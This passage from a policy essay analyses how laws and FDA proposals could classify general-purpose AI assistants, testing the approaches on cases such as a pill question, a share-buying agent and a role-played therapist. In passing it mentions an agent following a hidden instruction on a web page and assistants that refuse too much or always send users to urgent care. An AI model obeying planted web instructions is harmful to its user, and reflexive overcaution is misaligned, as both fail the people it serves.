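| Voice assistant on a speaker, with no lasting memory or emotional replies | Excluded | Probably not covered |

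The difference between California's and New York's definitions matters for a widower who talks to an assistant for an hour about his grief. He is using the product as a companion, whatever its maker designed it for. California's definition probably covers the assistant before he types anything, because that definition depends on what the product can do. New York's might not cover his use, because other people use the same product to write reports.

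Including a general-purpose assistant in California's category places little burden on its other users. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For users it knows to be minors, it must also give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. A teenager who spends an afternoon on homework would see an unnecessary reminder. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

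In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. His concern seems justified, because no provider can promise that a chatbot able to discuss anything will never do harm. A broad category is easier to accept when the law imposes duties as light as those in SB 243.

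### Whether general-purpose AI is the wrong target

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers should mostly avoid regulating general-purpose models as a class. The argument starts with older AI systems that did one task, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants. These systems all helped make decisions about people, so they raised similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, and one law could reasonably cover them.

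General-purpose AI can screen tenants too, but it also writes children's stories, drafts legal documents and produces computer code. Those uses raise concerns about age-appropriate material, client confidentiality and security flaws, which have little in common. A rule for the model has to leave out the details that make each use risky, so it is based mainly on technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it.

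Those measures are convenient but can cover the wrong things. A threshold for computing power could include a harmless climate model and miss a bot that spreads false information using little computing power. Companies can also redesign their products to escape a technical definition. Wang and colleagues compare this with European rules on genetically modified crops, which covered one laboratory technique. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be no safer. Wang and colleagues say such rules produce regulation that is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

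The same difficulty affects testing. Someone evaluating a loan-scoring system knows what the system should predict, which inputs it will receive and how to repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to measure, and its performance can change with the prompt or with further training by another company. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that testing a model before release can show where harm will occur. They recommend regulating uses and consequences, and examining every step that leads to a harm, including steps that don't involve AI.

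This objection is strong against giving an assistant one medical or financial status, but weaker against rules for the assistant itself, as opposed to the model underneath. OpenAI decides who can use ChatGPT, what the app remembers and how it responds to a teenager in distress. A tester can examine those decisions in the finished product, as Common Sense Media did, without knowing every way other companies might use the model.

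Regulating uses also works only if the rules for each use cover general-purpose products. At present, European device law and Britain's financial regulator mostly leave them out. If legislators followed Wang and colleagues without changing those rules, there might be nobody responsible for the products' answers about medicines and pensions. Their argument is better read as a case for repairing the rules for particular uses before adding another layer of regulation.

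Wang and colleagues do allow exceptions. They accept rules for the technology itself when three conditions hold:

- Rules for uses are impractical.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

Their examples include filters against sexual deepfakes and precautions against AI-assisted biological weapons. They also accept that the few companies building the largest models keep control over what they release and should not escape responsibility for later harm.

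### Duties that belong to the company

Some duties are shallow in the sense that Wang and colleagues criticise, but they are still worth having because they apply however the product is used. A company has to protect its models from theft, give someone the power to delay a release, and give staff a way to report dangers. Writing these duties separately for medical and financial answers would make little sense.

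The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses one such commitment in the code. Providers that sign the code must divide four responsibilities among their staff: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the system functions. They must give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report recommends practices from other safety-critical industries.

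California classifies the company more directly. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, places the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also requires developers of such models to report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

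A rule that makes the company responsible for risk can also cover models it hasn't released. A company can misuse or lose control of a model that it keeps for its own staff, but a product rule doesn't apply until there is a product. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Company duties would help the woman with the pills only indirectly. They might ensure that someone at the provider measures how often the assistant gives wrong doses and has the authority to act on the result, but they do not set an acceptable error rate or give her a right to compensation. Size thresholds also leave out small firms. The health app with the "AI Doctor" chatbot used another company's model, so the app's maker could fall below every threshold in SB 53 while giving medical advice to a very large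 number of people.

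## Classifying each function, tested on hard cases

Function classification would give separate legal status to separate features or uses of one AI assistant, much as a supermarket with a pharmacy needs a pharmacist only at the pharmacy counter. Answering personal medical questions could count as a medical device function and recommending investments as a regulated financial service, while help with spreadsheets would have no special status.

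Classifying each function separately would avoid the main drawback of a single status for the whole assistant, because a medical regulator would have no say over how the assistant writes stories. It would also allow duties that an output filter cannot carry out, since a regulator can examine a function before launch. However, someone typing into a chat window usually can't tell where one function ends and another starts, the way a shopper can see where a pharmacy counter begins.

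### The FDA's policy on products with several functions

American device law has classified software function by function since 2016. Congress barred the FDA from regulating a non-device software function merely because the same product contains a device function. The agency may still assess how the unregulated function affects the regulated one. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) extends the principle to hardware and defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product". Software that stores, transfers and analyses data therefore has three functions.

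The manufacturer does most of the sorting. For each function outside the review, it assesses whether that function affects the safety or effectiveness of the one under review, and whether the effect could be harmful. It must record every assessment for inspectors. Its application has to cover the other function only if the effect could be harmful, or if the manufacturer wants to advertise a helpful effect.

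One of the FDA's examples is a phone app that detects skin cancer from photographs. The FDA reviews the app but not the phone or its camera, and the maker has to show that the app works with the pictures the camera takes. An authorised product can therefore contain functions that the FDA never examined.

The policy would let the FDA review an assistant's answer about the blood-pressure pills and leave the explicit story alone. But the FDA also recommends keeping a reviewed function separate from the others in code and data. To find connections, it asks whether the functions share code or a screen, and whether one supplies data that the other relies on. For most assistants the answer to each question is yes, because one model writes everything in one window, often with one memory.

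The FDA allows such connections, but the maker has to explain them and control the risks. The maker also has to check whether a change to an unreviewed function could affect the reviewed one, and if so, may need to apply again. Retraining a model to write better dialogue could change its advice about missed doses, so nearly every update would need that check.

A provider could separate health questions from other uses by running a second copy of the model for them and leaving that copy unchanged while it updates the main model. Patients would then get an older model until the provider had tested the new one. That delay is reasonable if updates sometimes make medical answers worse, but not if they nearly always improve them.

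Another way is to give the model less to decide. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that combines a conversational language model with a fixed protocol and a clinician's supervision, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications. This design would suit the woman's question because the manufacturer has already written a short rule for a missed pill. The model would only need to find out which drug she takes and when she missed the pill. There is no such rule for a question about an unexplained pain.

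### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

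#### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests rating each function on two scales. The first measures how far the software goes in directing or taking action, from giving plain information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the FDA's examples. A score for the risk of future heart disease is only information, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs action. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Information alone can also rate as high risk. According to Innolitics, the FDA's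 paper puts advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom of the risk scale and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin near the top.

The scales distinguish between possible answers to the woman's question. Explaining what her drug does only informs her, while telling her to "skip the missed pill" directs her to act. The severity depends on the drug, which the assistant may have to ask about.

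Wording would not change the rating much. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A provider could not lower its rating by training the model to write "may", though it could under the test that delegates at the British workshop preferred. The FDA is also considering how to assess whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can drift into instructions.

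The agency asks about errors of both too little caution and too much. Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* reports that a Florida man is suing OpenAI because ChatGPT allegedly told him to "wait it out" when he had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. The opposite error is sending people with ordinary coughs to an emergency department. A provider that protected itself by having its assistant always recommend urgent care would do badly on the second count.

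#### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

Nobody can test an assistant on every question, and the FDA concedes that trying "may be unreasonable". Digital Health Insights reports that the agency compares assistants to medical students, who graduate without having faced every situation they will meet. The FDA therefore suggests assessing competence in two stages.

The benchmarking stage has ten proposed elements, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses by weight and answering consistently when a question is reworded. Another element tests whether the software stays within its purpose when a user pressures it or the conversation drifts off topic, and the FDA would also count excessive refusal as a failure. The confirmation stage could involve replaying real patients' questions, running the software silently alongside normal care or, for the riskiest functions, a clinical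 trial. Both stages would test the finished product, not just the underlying model.

An exam can sample across diseases, which largely answers OpenAI's complaint about disease-by-disease review. But an exam needs a pass mark, which comes from the product's requirements, and Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA skipped the earlier question of how makers should write those requirements. Writing them is manageable for UpDoc's product, but for a function described as "answers health questions", someone would have to decide how much cardiology and how much dermatology to require.

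The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, partly because studies before launch can bankrupt small companies. Lenz is less hopeful, and writes that the FDA has offered similar trades before but been reluctant to make them. For an assistant that changes every few weeks, monitoring seems more useful than studies before launch, because a study of the model from six months ago provides little evidence about the current one.

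#### Master files

Many health apps run on a model that another company built. The FDA suggests that model developers could send it a confidential file describing the training data, known failures, safety measures and plans for updates. An app maker could then refer to the file, with the developer's permission, in its own submission to the FDA. Submitting the file would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use.

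This would have helped a regulator examine the "AI Doctor" app, whose maker could not have known how OpenAI trained GPT-4. It adds little for ChatGPT, because OpenAI already has the information about its own model. According to Innolitics, the FDA recognises that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that sells access to thousands of companies loses little if it doesn't provide a file that a few medical customers ask for.

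#### Which functions are devices

The paper does not settle which functions are medical devices. As Covington notes, the FDA wrote that some or all of the generative AI functions now in use in health care may fall outside its focus. The 2020 policy on multiple functions also leaves open which functions are devices. Both documents explain how to handle a function already identified as a device, but the dispute over the pill question is about whether it belongs to a device function at all.

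Covington adds that the FDA did not explain how a position on the two scales relates to the agency's existing risk classes, which determine how much review a device needs. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the chart does not establish whether something is a device. Marty Makary's remark about ChatGPT and Google is also of little help, since the FDA's press release of 18 August names Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner.

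### What people told the FDA

The FDA set a 19 October deadline for comments and received more than 500, which gave conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, supported the two scales but wanted the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device. It also argued that the line between informing and directing is not obvious, and asked for worked examples. Its most useful warning was that if a small difference in description leads to a much heavier burden, makers may "design around category boundaries" instead of reducing risk.

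The Chamber also objected to treating software for patients as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasted a tool that collects points to raise at a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is sound, but it puts the woman's question in the riskier group because she plans to act on the answer before bed.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health professionals asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. The professionals have an interest in avoiding liability, but the argument is even stronger for a consumer assistant, because no doctor checks the model's output before it reaches the woman. If the developer isn't responsible,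 she bears the whole risk of a mistake.

### Questions in the ordinary chat

A status that covers only a health feature, such as ChatGPT Health, protects only people who open that feature. The research institute Data & Society made a related point about emotional support in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, filed in December 2025 in response to an earlier request. Its researchers found that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their makers intended.

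The best reply is to define the function by subject and have the provider route questions to it. Software would classify each request and send personal medical questions to the tested function, whichever window the user typed them in. Providers already do something similar. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models.

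Suppose 1.6% of a million messages ask for personal health guidance, which is Anthropic's figure for Claude. A router that finds 95% of them and misdirects 2% of the rest would produce these results:

- 15,200 health questions reach the tested function.
- 800 health questions stay in the ordinary chat.
- 19,680 other messages go to the health function by mistake.

As with the output filters, more than half of the routed messages are there by mistake. These mistakes do less harm, because a misdirected user can still get an answer. The health function would need to pass the spreadsheet question back, since it would score worse on the FDA's proposed tests if it either answered outside its purpose or refused too much. The 800 missed questions are more serious, because at a billion messages a day, 800,000 people would wrongly think they have the protection of a tested function.

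### Who draws the boundaries

In the FDA's policy, a function is a purpose, and the maker usually defines its product's purposes. A provider could therefore describe its assistant as having one function, "conversation", and have nothing to submit. Or it could build a health feature and keep it just inside an exemption. Free the People, an advocacy group that wants lighter regulation, complains in *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA* that companies do this by limiting their health features to wellness and managing chronic disease, because improving the features would create legal risk.

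Both complaints come from letting the maker's description decide the classification. The FDA's paper suggests a different practice, which Crowell & Moring describes as driven by substance and context, not labels. A regulator could publish a list of functions, such as "recommends a change to a named person's medicine", and test whether the assistant performs them when an ordinary user asks. The provider could still dispute borderline cases but could not avoid the list by renaming a feature.

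A published list will always lag behind what people use assistants for, and providers can stop just short of each entry. Scaling duties gradually with risk, as the Chamber suggests, would reduce the incentive to do so. For example, low-risk advice could carry a referral duty and high-risk advice a testing duty.

### Regulators who wait for each other

Dividing a product among regulators makes it easy for each to leave a problem to another. For example, a man might ask an assistant whether to cash in part of his pension to pay for a knee operation instead of waiting a year for one. A financial regulator could regard this as a health decision, and a medical regulator as a financial one.

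This problem arises even within medicine in the United States, where the FDA regulates devices and the states license doctors. RAPS reported that at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, some panel members questioned whether the agency should be involved with generative AI at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Testing software the way physicians are tested makes the overlap more obvious. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts worry about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and about confusion between regulators.

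A lead regulator, modelled on the FDA's lead centre for combination products, would help. The provider would give it one list of the assistant's functions, and the lead would assign each function to an authority and set a date for a decision. Questions that fall between two authorities would stay with the lead until one of them accepted responsibility. The lead would need the power to set temporary duties itself, because otherwise nobody would regulate the functions still waiting for an authority.

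### Seven cases under each approach

Four harder cases join the three requests from the woman's evening:

- The 15-year-old girl asks about emergency contraception.
- A novelist asks for a hospital scene in which a nurse gives an accurate dose of a real drug.
- A man asks the assistant to play a therapist, then talks about his own depression.
- A user tells an AI agent to buy £2,000 of a named company's shares through his brokerage account.

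The table shows how current law treats each case and what the three approaches would require. The product column assumes that the strictest category governs the whole product, and each row lists the requirements that case alone would trigger. A main-purpose rule would impose no duties in any of these cases. The function column assumes that a regulator defines the functions and the provider routes requests to them.

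| Case | Existing tests | Output | Product | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit story | Share and publication tests not met; capability test exempts ordinary safeguards | Age check before the story | Age check for every user | One age check to switch on adult writing |
| Two pills | Purpose test, unclear in the US and mostly not met in Europe | Referral to a pharmacist | Premarket review of everything | Tested medication function answers |
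| Pension | Activity test, arguably met but disputed | Questions about debts and savings first | Financial authorisation, with duties across the product | Advice duties for investment recommendations only |
| Contraception | Purpose test, as for the pills | Age check and urgent referral, which conflict | Age check before any reply | Medication function answers with no age check |
| Dose in a novel | None | Warning or refusal if the filter misreads the scene | Medically reviewed model writes the novel | None, because the request is for fiction |
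| Role-played therapist | Illinois's activity test, arguably; California's companion law, probably | Referral when a reply gives treatment advice | Review or a therapy licence for everything | None, unless role-play counts as therapy |
| Share purchase | Activity test, met by the broker and unclear for the provider | None, because the order contains no advice | Broker's licence, with duties across the product | Licence or licensed partner, and confirmation before each order |

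The table omits the medium test because it does not cover assistants. In every row, an age label would apply to the whole app. The authorship test mainly determines who pays after something goes wrong.

The next table shows who would lose under each approach, either by going unprotected or by facing a restriction that doesn't help them.

| Case | Output | Product | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit story | Adults whose lawful writing triggers the filter | Teenagers who want homework help | Teenagers whose ordinary role-play turns sexual |
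| Two pills | Anyone given a wrong dose with a correct referral | People who need none of this and wait for updates | People whose question the router misses |
| Pension | People whose advice emerges over many messages | People who cannot afford an adviser, if the provider refuses | People whose details sit in the assistant's memory, unseen by the router |
| Contraception | The girl, if the age check comes first | The girl | The girl, if the router sends her to adult writing |
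| Dose in a novel | The novelist | The novelist, who gets an older model | Someone who uses a story to get a dose and takes it |
| Role-played therapist | The man, if each reply looks harmless alone | People who only want to talk about a bad day | The man |
| Share purchase | The user, if the agent buys the wrong thing | Everyone who never trades | Users who would rather skip the confirmation |

A delay could do the girl lasting harm, which is much worse than the novelist having to look up a dose or reword the request. Function classification handles her case best, because a regulator can decide in advance that questions about medicines need no proof of age. An output rule would need an explicit order of priority to do the same.

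The approaches differ most on the share purchase and the role-played therapist.

### The agent that buys shares

A user asks an AI agent to buy £2,000 of shares in a named company. The agent opens his brokerage account, fills in an order and submits it. A filter for financial advice finds none in the request or in the agent's reply that the order has gone through, because no one has recommended anything. The agent could still cause serious harm by choosing a company with a similar name, placing the order twice or following a hidden instruction on a web page it visited.

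The broker's licence covers only part of this. The broker receives a valid order from its customer's account and has no reason to suspect that the customer wanted something else. Britain regulates arranging deals in investments as well as advising on them, but exempts companies that merely let the parties communicate. An agent that fills in and submits the order probably does more than that.

An output rule could cover an agent that trades for users only if "output" included actions, and the duty would then depend on what the agent did rather than what it wrote. Classifying the whole assistant as a broker would burden people who never trade, and most providers would probably drop the trading feature.

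Function classification works for an agent that acts on a user's financial account because the user has to connect the account and give permission, which makes it clear when the function begins. The FDA's activity scale also fits this case better than the law on advice does, since it treats acting as separate from informing and usually riskier. The FDA's proposed tests for agents include whether they recognise when a tool has failed and whether they stop for a person's approval before irreversible steps. A financial regulator could use both tests and add a spending limit.

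If the user typed "Invest £2,000 sensibly" instead, the agent would choose the shares as well as buy them. That would add a personal recommendation to the purchase and come close to managing his money for him. The regulator would need to treat this as a different function, even though the user opened the same account and gave the same permission.

### The role-played therapist

The man with depression asks the assistant to play a therapist called Dr Ellis and talks to the character every night for three months. In the seventh week he mentions that he has stopped taking his antidepressant.

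An output rule might help that night, since the assistant would have to refer him to a doctor if the filter recognised the reply as treatment advice. On the other nights, nothing would require anyone to notice that a man with depression had replaced treatment with a character.

Product classification could protect him earlier. A law like California's requires the provider to have a procedure for suicidal thoughts in place for every conversation before he types anything. But a man who stops taking his tablets has not necessarily expressed suicidal thoughts, so the procedure might never start. A stricter status, such as one requiring a therapy licence for the whole assistant, would probably lead the provider to refuse all emotional conversations, including with the widower who only wanted to talk about his wife.

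It can be hard to identify the function to classify. Researchers at Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI, distinguish general-purpose models that people use for mental health support from customised personas, in which extra software tells a general model to act as, for example, a therapist. A published persona has a name, a maker and written instructions that a regulator can examine. But the man created Dr Ellis himself with one sentence, and no company offered the character to anyone.

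Companies also have reason not to offer a therapy chatbot openly. FDA advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for people with major depression who did not want traditional therapy. According to RAPS, they hesitated to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including children and adolescents. Companies will prefer to let users improvise therapy with a general-purpose chatbot if an openly offered therapy chatbot requires a clinician and improvised use requires nothing.

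A regulator could instead define the function by conduct, so that repeated conversations about one person's mental health would count as therapy whatever the user called them. The provider would then move the man to a tested mode, perhaps with the same voice and name so that he didn't feel abandoned. Testers could play patients over several weeks to check whether the assistant notices that someone has stopped treatment. The rule would have to require more than one conversation, or it would also cover ordinary chats about a bad week at work. Any threshold would leave some people like this man unprotected at first and would eventually treat some grieving widowers as patients.
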